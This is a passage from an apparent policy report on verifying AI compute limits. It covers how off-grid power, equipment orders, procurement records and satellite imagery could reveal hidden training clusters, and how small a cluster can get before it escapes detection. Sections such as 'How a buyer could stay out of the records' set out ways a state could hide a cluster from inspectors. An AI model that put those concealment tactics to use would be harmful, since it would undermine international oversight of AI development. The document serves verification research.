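Generating 100 MW of electricity on site at 40% efficiency also releases 150 MW of heat, mostly in exhaust at 400 to 550 °C. The computers and their cooling turn the electricity into heat too, so the site releases 250 MW, two and a half times as much as a site that buys its power. A surface at 500 °C emits about fifty times as much infrared light as one at 17 °C, so a hot exhaust stack stands out in a thermal image far more than a chiller. An owner can make the stack less visible by using the exhaust to make steam for a steam turbine, which cools the exhaust to around 100 °C, but such plants are larger and take longer to build.

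Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. At the rate Holbrook and colleagues use for well-controlled turbines, 100 MW would emit about 97 short tons a year, just under the 100 tons at which an American plant needs a federal operating permit as well as its construction permit. That is about 10 kilograms an hour, probably too little for today's satellites to detect, since their nitrogen dioxide pixels are several kilometers wide. So for a site this size, nitrogen oxides matter mainly because they require permits. Thomas found many of the 59 projects through such permits, which often list the exact turbine models.

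The same arithmetic for other sources uses typical efficiencies:

| Source | What it needs for a steady 100 MW | Heat from generation | Main traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines (40%) | 24,000 m³ of gas an hour | 150 MW | Hot stacks, pipeline, air permit |
| Fuel cells (50 to 60%) | 16,000 to 19,000 m³ of gas an hour | 67 to 100 MW | Pipeline, rows of cabinets |
| Solar panels and batteries | 8 to 10 km² of land | Very little | Panels, battery containers |
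| Small nuclear reactor (33%) | About 2 tonnes of uranium fuel a year | 200 MW | Long construction, reactor cooling, licensing |
| Hydropower | 113 m³ of water a second falling 100 m | Almost none | Dam or diverted river |
| Coal plant (35%) | About 1,000 tonnes of coal a day | 190 MW | Stack, coal pile, trains |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without a flame, and they would suit a secretive owner better than turbines. They emit almost no nitrogen oxides. Developers of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico replaced their planned turbines with 2,450 MW of fuel cells and now expect to emit about 37 tons a year, or 1.5 tons per 100 MW. Fuel cells can also require little paperwork. Texas regulators authorized a proposed 560 MW plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee. But fuel cells still need nearly as much gas as turbines would.

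Solar panels in a sunny region produce 20 to 25 percent of their rated output on average, so a steady 100 MW takes 400 to 500 MW of panels, at about two hectares per megawatt. Getting through a 15-hour winter night would also take some 1,500 megawatt-hours of batteries, or about 400 containers, and a cloudy week would take far more. The largest trial so far, a Nevada data center run by Crusoe and Redwood Materials, uses only 12 MW of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, which means about 40 hours of interruptions. Ten square kilometers of panels would be easy to see even in a free satellite image, but solar farms of that size are common in western China, so the unusual feature would be the lack of a power line leaving the site.

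A small reactor needs little fuel and gives off no smoke, but it takes years to build, and in most countries international nuclear inspectors would want to see it. Dams are rare enough for analysts to list and check each one. Coal would give outsiders the most to photograph, since a month's reserve is 30,000 tonnes, but it is also the most ordinary choice in a country where many factories already have their own coal plants.

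An off-grid site needs extra equipment to handle the pulse of a training run, because its own generators must absorb the swings that a regional grid would otherwise spread out. At Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, enough to wear out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the jumps. The utility's instruments would no longer detect the pulse, but rows of battery containers would be visible beside the turbines.

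### The turbines in Memphis

The best-documented example of on-site power is also at Colossus 1. When the local chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, officials said little about how xAI would power it. Residents noticed rows of gas turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In August the law center, a nonprofit that brings environmental lawsuits, asked the county health department for the site's air permits, and the department found none. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines.

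The aerial photographs the law center obtained that spring showed 35 turbines, but not how many were running. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were. The law center sent up a second flight with a photographer carrying a handheld thermal camera, as Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes. The thermal images, which the law center dates to April 24, showed more than 30 turbines running, over twice as many as the permit application covered. The county had not yet approved any.

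xAI did not answer by disputing the count. The programmer Willison quotes a news report in which the company's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. County officials also maintained that the turbines did not need one, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In June the law center warned, on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP, that it would sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its application did not cover, and on July 2 the county approved the other 15. By the end of the summer, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, was also serving the site, according to a legal notice from Earthjustice, an environmental law group. The law center appealed the permit, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December.

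xAI used the same approach for its next data center, Colossus 2, but put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. The NAACP says that the company installed them between August and December 2025. The first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even portable turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later a thermal drone recorded at least 15 running, according to DroneXL (2026). In March Mississippi approved 41 turbines for the site.

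The NAACP sued in April, alleging that xAI had at least 27 turbines there, totaling 495 MW, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is more than 340 tons per 100 MW, over three times the rate for well-controlled turbines. The Justice Department tried to end the case. After the judge refused on October 19, it filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the case (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 the judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the lawsuit go ahead (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

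The thermal flight was more informative for estimating a cluster's power than any image of cooling equipment. Each turbine has its own stack, which is hot only when the turbine runs. The Southaven turbines average about 18 MW each by the NAACP's figures, so an analyst can multiply that by the number of hot stacks. This gives an upper limit, because a turbine at half load also has hot exhaust.

Memphis is weaker evidence that outsiders would find an off-grid cluster, because xAI had announced where it was building, and in both places people on the ground noticed the turbines before anyone flew over them. The one remote measurement that might have revealed the turbines without a tip was ambiguous. A study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide in the area rose by 3 percent after xAI arrived, but small shifts in traffic or weather could also cause a change of that size.

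### Clusters beside plants that already exist

Southaven was easier to overlook because the site had been a power plant, where stacks and a gas pipeline look normal. They look even more normal at a plant that never closed.

A new load would stand out more at a plant that normally runs little. Epoch AI lists 23 gas plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One of them, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates about 2 percent of what it could in a year. A constant 100 MW load would raise its output about sevenfold, and anyone following its published generation would notice. The same load at a 1,000 MW coal plant that normally runs at 60 percent of capacity would increase the coal burned by about 17 percent, which could be mistaken for the effect of a cold winter.

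The owner could also avoid burning extra fuel by selling less power to the grid. An Associated Press photograph shows an Amazon data center under construction next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactors give off the same heat whoever buys their electricity. The heat from the computers could also be hard to notice if it left through the power plant's cooling towers. A coal plant producing 600 MW already releases nearly 1,000 MW of waste heat, so another 100 MW would be a modest change.

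Records can make up for this where regulators require them. Texas requires a state review when certain existing plants start supplying a large customer on site, and in May 2026 regulators approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Under some of the options that FERC has set for PJM, a data center beside a power plant must have a separate meter from the generator, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. A foreign government would have the same information about its own plants but no reason to share it.

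Factories with their own power plants could provide similar cover. An aluminum smelter that uses 500 MW could shut down a fifth of its furnaces and give their electricity to a cluster without changing its coal deliveries, and it might have room for the computers. It would then produce about 60,000 tonnes less aluminum a year. Outsiders might notice that in trade figures, but only if they had already picked out the smelter.

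### Which signals move and which disappear

When a cluster doesn't use the grid, the electric utility has no hourly meter readings or other evidence of its power use. If the cluster runs on gas power, the gas supplier and the air regulator hold much of the paperwork instead. A government searching its own territory can ask both to list their largest steady users, as it would ask a utility. It would also have to ask power plants what they supply to customers on site.

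Outside observers lose less when a cluster makes its own power, because they rarely had the grid meter readings. A new gas or coal plant makes the cluster easier for them to find, because it adds heat, machinery and deliveries. Solar panels don't add this heat, but they take up a very large, ordinary-looking field. The hardest cluster for outsiders to find is one that takes its power from an existing plant, because the stacks, fuel and most of the heat were already there. They would have to recognize the data center itself, from its halls and cooling equipment, among other industrial machinery.

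## What purchases of power and cooling equipment show

An owner who puts a cluster beside an existing power plant still has to buy transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment, usually from other companies. Outsiders could in principle learn from the suppliers' order books, and from related customs forms and tenders, that someone is planning a cluster before there is a building to photograph.

### Ordering before the ground is broken

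Manufacturers build large transformers to order, for the voltages and capacity of a particular connection, and buyers now wait years for them. In mid-2025, a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks for an ordinary power transformer and 144 weeks for one that connects a power plant to the grid, according to 赵's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*. Before the pandemic, the wait was 12 to 16 weeks. Later reports are similar. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) gives a wait of more than two years in November 2026, and *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years.

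*The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) estimates that a data center building takes about two years to construct. A developer who faces a 128-week (29-month) wait for a transformer therefore has to order it at least five months before construction starts. The wait for gas turbines is longer. Siemens Energy quotes about three years, and in July GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

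The gap between ordering equipment and visible construction would be wider for the fastest projects. The first building at OpenAI's Abilene site was running about 16 months after land clearing began, so with an average wait for delivery, someone would have had to order its transformers in spring 2023, a year before a satellite could have photographed any work there. Or the developer may have skipped the queue by taking over another buyer's order or finding a transformer in stock. Fast builders need to do this, so the original order doesn't show where the transformer ended up.

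Even an early order may not show where the equipment is going. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron, the oil company, ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Someone who saw the order then would have learned only that an oil company wanted a power plant. Buyers can also pay for "slots", or places in a factory's production schedule, without having a site.

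### A few makers of turbines, many makers of everything else

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, supply two-thirds of the gas-fired capacity under construction worldwide, according to a Global Energy Monitor count summarized in Greentech Lead's *GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power lead gas turbine market*. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that are quicker to install. GE Vernova and Baker Hughes had about 85 percent of that market in 2024, and both use engines from GE Aerospace, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*. Two or three companies could therefore name the buyers of most of these turbines. They would often also know where the turbines ended up, because they usually sell maintenance with them.

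Gas turbines have so many buyers that an order for one AI cluster is hard to pick out. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts GE Vernova's orders and reservations at 116 gigawatts (GW), Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 GW and Mitsubishi's at 32 to 35 GW. A power plant for a 100 MW cluster would be about one part in 2,200 of the total. Siemens Energy's executives expect demand from many other industries to continue whatever happens to data centers, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026).

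The number of suppliers is also growing. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that Ansaldo, an Italian maker, has returned. Operators who can't get turbines can use gas engines instead, like those at OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas.

Transformers come from many more factories. According to 赵, the United States imports about 80 percent of its large transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, so its customs service has records of most deliveries. Only one American company still makes the special steel for transformer cores. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production 50 percent by 2030, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026).

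The market for the remaining equipment is spread across more suppliers, which quote a wait for each order, from a few months to about two years. Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce sell many of the largest diesel generators. Schneider Electric, Eaton, ABB and Siemens are prominent in switchgear, and Trane, Carrier, Daikin and Johnson Controls in chillers. All of these companies have Chinese competitors.

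Liquid cooling is the newest of these markets. Its main product is the coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that connects the chips' liquid loop to the building's water loop. Vertiv and Schneider Electric are large suppliers, but competent makers of pumps and heat exchangers can enter the business, and many have.

### A shopping list for 100 MW

Suppose a site has 100 MW of facility power and 80 MW of IT power, enough for the roughly 560 racks in NVIDIA's 100 MW Rubin design. The cooling plant must remove the computers' 80 MW of heat and perhaps 5 MW of electrical losses. If liquid carries 85 percent of the computers' heat, the coolant distribution units must handle 68 MW. Dividing these loads by common product sizes gives rough equipment quantities.

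| Item | Quantity for 100 MW | Wait in 2026 | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | 2, each able to carry the whole site | 2 to 3 years, sometimes 4 | Utilities, factories, wind and solar farms |
| Small transformers beside the halls | 40 to 80 | Months to over a year | Any large building |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 50 to 100 cabinets | Months to over a year | Utilities, factories, hospitals |
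| Diesel generators of 2.5 to 3 MW | 35 to 45, fewer at many AI sites | Up to about 2 years | Hospitals, mines, ordinary data centers |
| Air-cooled chillers | 50 to 65 | Months to about a year | Hospitals, factories, ordinary data centers |
| Coolant distribution units of 1 to 2 MW | 35 to 70, plus spares | Months | Supercomputing centers |
| Gas turbines of 18 MW, if the site makes its own power | 6, plus spares | 3 to 5 years for large models | Utilities, oil and gas companies |

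Nearly all the power and cooling equipment bought for a large AI cluster is ordinary. A town's substation may have the same pair of main transformers, and a cloud data center with no AI chips buys the same generators and chillers. Only the coolant distribution units are distinctive, since few buildings other than AI data centers and supercomputing centers need tens of megawatts of liquid cooling for electronics. But these units are small, quick to make and available from dozens of companies, so they are easy to buy quietly. The equipment that is hardest to buy quietly is the least useful for identifying an AI cluster.

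A combination of orders is better evidence than any single one. An electric steel mill needs transformers for 100 MW but not chillers or backup generators of similar capacity. A hospital needs chillers and generators, but at a tenth of the size. A chip factory's orders are more like a data center's, but it seldom buys enough generators to run its whole load. Only data centers routinely buy transformers, cooling and backup power of about the same capacity. Orders for coolant distribution units then distinguish AI sites from most other data centers.

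To use this pattern, an analyst has to know that all the orders are for one address. But the utility may buy the main transformers, while an electrical contractor buys the switchgear and a mechanical contractor buys the chillers, each from a different supplier. The developer may be the only one with the full list.

Nuclear export controls make a similar distinction. A "trigger list" covers goods especially designed for nuclear use, whose sale brings inspection, and a second list covers goods that also have ordinary uses. In an equivalent scheme for AI clusters, coolant distribution units might belong on the first list, while transformers are too common even for the second.

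### What Chinese records gave away

Public records have revealed many AI data centers in China, although most of the buyers were not trying to hide. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps 207 AI data centers belonging to Chinese organizations. Strider is a private intelligence company, and SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American nonprofit that works on technology and national security.

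Strider's analysts searched Chinese-language public sources for two terms, "intelligence computing center" and "supercomputing center". They kept sites announced before March 2025 that an authoritative Chinese source described as serving deep learning, machine learning or similar work. They recorded each site's address, status, capacity and owners where they could. Of the 207 sites, 106 were operational and 101 only announced. The sites had 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers. Including direct parent companies, the total was 856 organizations, of which 88 had ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or bodies under American sanctions.

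Strider's list is fairly complete, but it is hard to know exactly how complete. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 AI computing centers built or under construction by mid-2024. Even if that count included every site on Strider's list, the list would cover at most 83 percent of those centers, and less if some of its announced sites came after the count.

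The capacity figures are weaker evidence. Strider and SCSP count a total of more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), but that total includes halls that may take five to ten years to fill. It also mixes operations at different precisions, which can change the estimated number of chips by a factor of two. Data center operators and local governments seeking investment also have reasons to announce large numbers.

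Strider and SCSP name the companies behind an AI data center 30 meters under the sea off Hainan, which ordinary satellite photographs would not show. The companies include Highlander, which is under American sanctions. Baker and colleagues noted that a hidden underwater cluster would depend on a few companies, and public records have already identified one of them.

Bloomberg's July 2025 investigation *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. It found that companies in China's western deserts planned to install more than 115,000 NVIDIA chips that the United States does not allow them to buy without a license. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the plans covered 39 projects in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, with about 80,500 of the chips intended for one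 compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. By the rule of thumb for H100s, that compound would draw 80 to 113 MW, making it about the size of the site in the table.

The reporters then checked the paperwork on the ground and confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that at least seven of the projects had started construction or secured tenders by June 2025. Bloomberg asked people familiar with the American investigations into chip smuggling, and none of them had known about the building program that the public records revealed. Those people were not necessarily the ones in Washington who study satellite images.

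Although the buildings existed, the documents could not show whether the companies had the 115,000 chips they planned to install in them. Bloomberg found no evidence that the companies had obtained that many or could do so, and two former senior officials thought all of China had closer to 25,000.

Buyers were just as open in later tenders. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a December 2025 review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, describes a tender from Urumqi for a center with over 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei processors. Other tenders were for a single server.

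C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates security questions with public data, has used the same kinds of documents. For *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), its report on surveillance in the Uyghur region, it searched about 420,000 projects for mentions of data centers. Regional authorities and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that runs towns and farms, had approved the projects. One of the data center operators is China Telecom's Xinjiang branch, which has at least four data centers in the region (C4ADS 2026).

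Kondi set out to trace Western technology and its users, so the report is not a list of clusters. One of its two case studies is a vocational school's contract, worth about $113,000, that specified ten desktop computers and 15 face-recognition devices, down to the processor models. Keyword searches return small projects like this along with the large sites, and someone has to sort them.

For its September report on chip diversion, C4ADS (2026) used procurement contracts, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. The contracts showed Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The trade data showed 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

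The 56 chips would fill seven servers, far too few for any satellite to find. C4ADS could find them because public institutions publish their contracts, which a private company buying 10,000 chips doesn't have to do. Searching procurement records therefore depends on whether the buyer has to publish, and the size of the purchase matters much less than it does in satellite imagery.

These investigations all relied on approvals, chip tenders, chip shipments and announcements. None found a site by tracking transformers or chillers, so the idea that power and cooling equipment would expose a cluster is still based on reasoning about the supply chain, not on actual cases.

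### How a buyer could stay out of the records

A state determined to hide a cluster would start by making its purchases look routine. State Grid buys many transformers every year, and if it ordered two more of a standard size for a cluster, the manufacturer would have no reason to notice. Private buyers can use resellers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes restricted chips bought within large orders for many products, often through regional resellers without an NVIDIA license. Hiding chillers this way would be easier because nobody restricts them.

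Buyers can also stockpile. Large transformers last for decades, so a state that expected an AI agreement could order spares years in advance and store them. The shortage gives everyone an innocent reason to do this. Buyers can also use second-hand equipment, since old factories have transformers and some companies turn retired aircraft engines into generators. A cluster built at a former smelter may need no new main transformers.

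Foreign suppliers are a poor source of information about China because Chinese companies make most of the transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers used there. Gas turbines are a partial exception, because GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Power and Siemens Energy have 71 percent of the gas capacity under construction in Asia, according to Global Energy Monitor. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects China to add only large gas plants, mostly near the coast, so an order for several small turbines at an inland site would be unusual. But a secretive Chinese owner would more likely use coal, with boilers and generators from Chinese factories.

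According to Enlit, the International Energy Agency has warned that some of the power electronics and transformers that AI servers require depend on inputs from a few producers, notably in China. Chinese suppliers, and through them the Chinese government, may therefore know more about American purchases than American suppliers know about Chinese purchases.

Finally, China could stop publishing tenders. Kondi already describes the country's information environment as restrictive, and eight data center operators in Yiwu ignored or refused Bloomberg's interview requests or cancelled interviews. Local governments publish approvals and tenders for domestic reasons, such as attracting bidders and showing that they follow procurement rules. Beijing could exempt AI projects from publication if it decided that foreign readers were learning too much, and an agreement limiting AI would give it a strong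 reason to. But if publication stopped entirely, fewer companies would bid, and a sudden gap in a region that used to publish everything would be a clue to hidden projects.

### Trying the method on known sites

A retrospective test could show how useful equipment orders are for identifying AI data centers. A government would use its legal powers to collect suppliers' orders from 2021 to 2026 for transformers, generators, chillers and coolant distribution units. These would include deliveries to 60 known AI data centers and to several hundred hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers. The organizers would remove the buyers' names, and analysts would try to pick out the AI sites and say when they first suspected each one.

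The test would measure a true positive rate, a false positive rate, and the warning time between the first suspicious order and the first ground clearing visible in satellite images. The organizers should then repeat it using only data a foreign government could get, such as customs data and published tenders. If most of the performance disappeared, the method would be useful to governments policing their own territory but of little help for finding a rival's clusters.

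Independent researchers could now do an easier check on the Chinese records. Strider's list stops at March 2025, so enough time has passed to look at satellite images of the 101 sites that had only been announced by then, and of the 39 in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and count how many exist. The count would show how far an analyst can trust a tender.

Comparing Strider's list with a second one, compiled from satellite images alone, would also help to estimate how many sites both have missed:

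total sites ≈ (sites on the first list × sites on the second list) ÷ sites on both lists

If the second list had 60 sites and 40 of them were among Strider's 207, the estimated total would be about 310. The formula assumes that appearing on one list makes a site no more likely to appear on the other. Large sites are more likely to be on both, so the true total would probably be higher.

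## How small a cluster can be and still be found

Smaller sites are less visible in photographs, thermal images, electricity records and equipment orders. How much that matters depends on what a small cluster can do.

### What 10,000 chips can do in a month

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is half its speed on the 8-bit numbers that define H100e. In a real training run, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose they average 35 percent of peak speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^23 operations a day:

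10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^23

At this rate, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 3 days, 10^25 takes 33 days and 10^26 takes 11 months. With ten times as many chips, each run takes a tenth of the time.

| Cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years | 900 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |
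| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |

Training in 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times, and a badly tuned run could double them.

A patient owner can therefore use fewer chips, up to a point. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take nine years, and by then the model would be long out of date. With the largest clusters in the table, a forbidden run may end before the free Sentinel-2 satellites have passed twice. Inspectors can't count on catching such a run in progress, so they have to find the building, which stands for years.

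### Limits from 16 chips upward

Four draft agreements from 2025 set very different thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The four are a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and several co-authors against the premature creation of superintelligence, a global "pause button" for AI proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Most of them ban training runs above one threshold and require a license or monitoring above a lower one. Three also set limits on clusters.

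| Proposal | Banned run | License or monitoring | Limits on the cluster | H100s for a banned run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and co-authors | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring from 16 H100s | 370 (0.4 to 0.5 MW) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | 3,700 (4 to 5 MW) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | License from 100 H100s, ban from 10,000 | 370,000 (370 to 520 MW) |
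| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | License from 1,000 H100s, ban from 100,000 | 370,000 (370 to 520 MW) |

Miotti and Aguirre state their cluster limits in operations a second. The table converts these to H100s at 10^15 operations a second per chip. The last column uses the arithmetic above, with 1 to 1.4 kW of facility power per chip.

A verifier enforcing Miotti's limit on clusters would have to find sites of 10 to 14 MW, which are harder to spot from orbit than the sites of several hundred megawatts associated with a 10^27 training run. The limit on clusters is far stricter than the 10^27 ban on runs, because the largest legal cluster would need nine years to reach 10^27. The licensing rule applies to as few as 100 chips, which draw about as much power as a supermarket.

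Other limits in the same draft help explain the threshold of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10^20 operations a day, so they reach 10^22 in three weeks. They would need seven months to reach 10^23, the point at which Scher and co-authors ban further training of a finished model. Sixteen chips may also be enough to run a frontier model. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources could reveal an out-of-control AI system, put the minimum at 8 to 16 chips. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, need 72 or more.

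Scher and Thiergart point out that the size to watch for depends on which activity is dangerous. Training a large model from scratch takes the most computing power. If the danger lies in adapting or running an existing model, a verifier would have to find far smaller clusters, and for small models even laptops.

### Most of this year's Claude models

Until this month, outsiders could only guess how much computation the best models took. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that the figure includes the later training stages. A model's training total does not normally include the experiments that led to it, which may take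 more computation than the training run itself.

By the arithmetic above, a run of 10^26 operations takes 37,000 H100s for 90 days, at a site of 37 to 52 MW. Some of the models took "considerably less". A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in a little over three months. The giant campuses seem to exist mostly for other work, such as experiments and serving many users.

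*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of training runs there, replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. He notes that McCandlish's statement covers most of this year's models, not all, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more than 10^26. For the mid-sized Opus 4 models, Nesov now guesses about 25,000 H100s, half the earlier estimate. Those chips would need a site of 25 to 35 MW, still above the size at which satellites start to miss sites. They would have about 3 percent of the computing power at Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana.

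According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's McCandlish said that a rule based on 10^26 FLOPs of training computation alone could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other developers may need more computation for an equally good model. A covert project would need Anthropic's methods, or equally good ones, to train with as little computation.

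### A target that shrinks

The computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls every year as developers find better algorithms, data and training techniques. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls this algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed vary widely.

Scher and Thiergart use a rate of algorithmic progress of threefold a year, from a 2024 study, and the Institute for Progress thinks at least tenfold is possible. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the highest rate, based on how much less computing power later models need to match an earlier one. A critic objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, which are widely believed to have been trained inefficiently with a great deal of computing power, and which later models easily beat. Without those models, the critic expected a rate close to the older estimates.

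A covert project would nevertheless be doing something close to catch-up, since it would try to reach a known capability with whatever methods had become available. The critic's distinction still matters, because we can infer little about catching up with an efficient model from catching up with a wasteful one.

These rates determine how long a search for buildings stays useful. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to become unreliable below about 10 MW. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today needs 37 to 52 MW of H100s for 90 days. If the operations required fall threefold a year, the power needed would drop below 10 MW in 14 to 18 months. At tenfold a year it would take seven to nine months, and at sixtyfold four or five.

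Newer chips would shorten this further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, which would cut the 14 to 18 months to between 10 and 13. This applies only if the hidden site keeps getting new chips, which it couldn't do if chip tracking worked from the start of an agreement.

AI may also be speeding up algorithmic progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. The result doesn't translate directly into a rate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and because faster improvement in models is not the same as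 training with less compute. But it makes the threefold figure look low.

### What an image classifier caught and missed

The 10 MW threshold comes from an image classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that judges from a satellite picture whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it caught every data center above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer had labeled one of the smallest as a university cluster. A cluster like that may fill only a room or two of a larger building, where a photograph of the roof would not reveal it.

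Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the number of larger sites or the false positive rate, and without these figures a true positive rate of 100 percent means little. A classifier that labeled every building a data center would also have a true positive rate of 100 percent.

The four misses are also weak evidence, because a method that found half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about one time in sixteen. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, and the largest miss was 3.2 MW, so Clymer can't have tested any site between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier may start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is the round number at its upper end.

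### The same cluster at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten support the figure with a separate argument about cooling equipment, assuming 1 kW per H100e. They expect every method to work at 100,000 H100e, or 100 MW, if nobody is hiding the site.

A data center with 10,000 H100e would probably have cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building would look odd.

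The argument is weaker than it first appears. The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3 percent is well over 100,000. Most of those probably have one small unit on the roof, which an analyst could tell from a row of towers on the ground, but nobody has counted the exceptions. A new AI site may also have no towers. A 10 MW site with air-cooled chillers like Abilene's would need only five to seven chillers, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans.

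At 1,000 H100e, or 1 MW, even the typical design has only air-cooled chillers, the same kind that hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have. Chillers cool 19 percent of American commercial floor space. Electricity records help a little because the cluster's load is steady through the night, but cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and large hospitals also have steady loads.

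A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One commercial model of such a container has two to six cooling units between the racks and ordinary condensers outside. Similar packaged air conditioners stand on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The cluster's 100 kW load is typical of a medium-sized business, and the United States has millions of those.

There are also more real data centers at smaller sizes. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They thought this estimate was probably too low, because their sources missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

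| Cluster | Facility power | Outdoor cooling | Buildings with similar equipment | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Dozens of chillers or towers | A few very large factories | No estimate |
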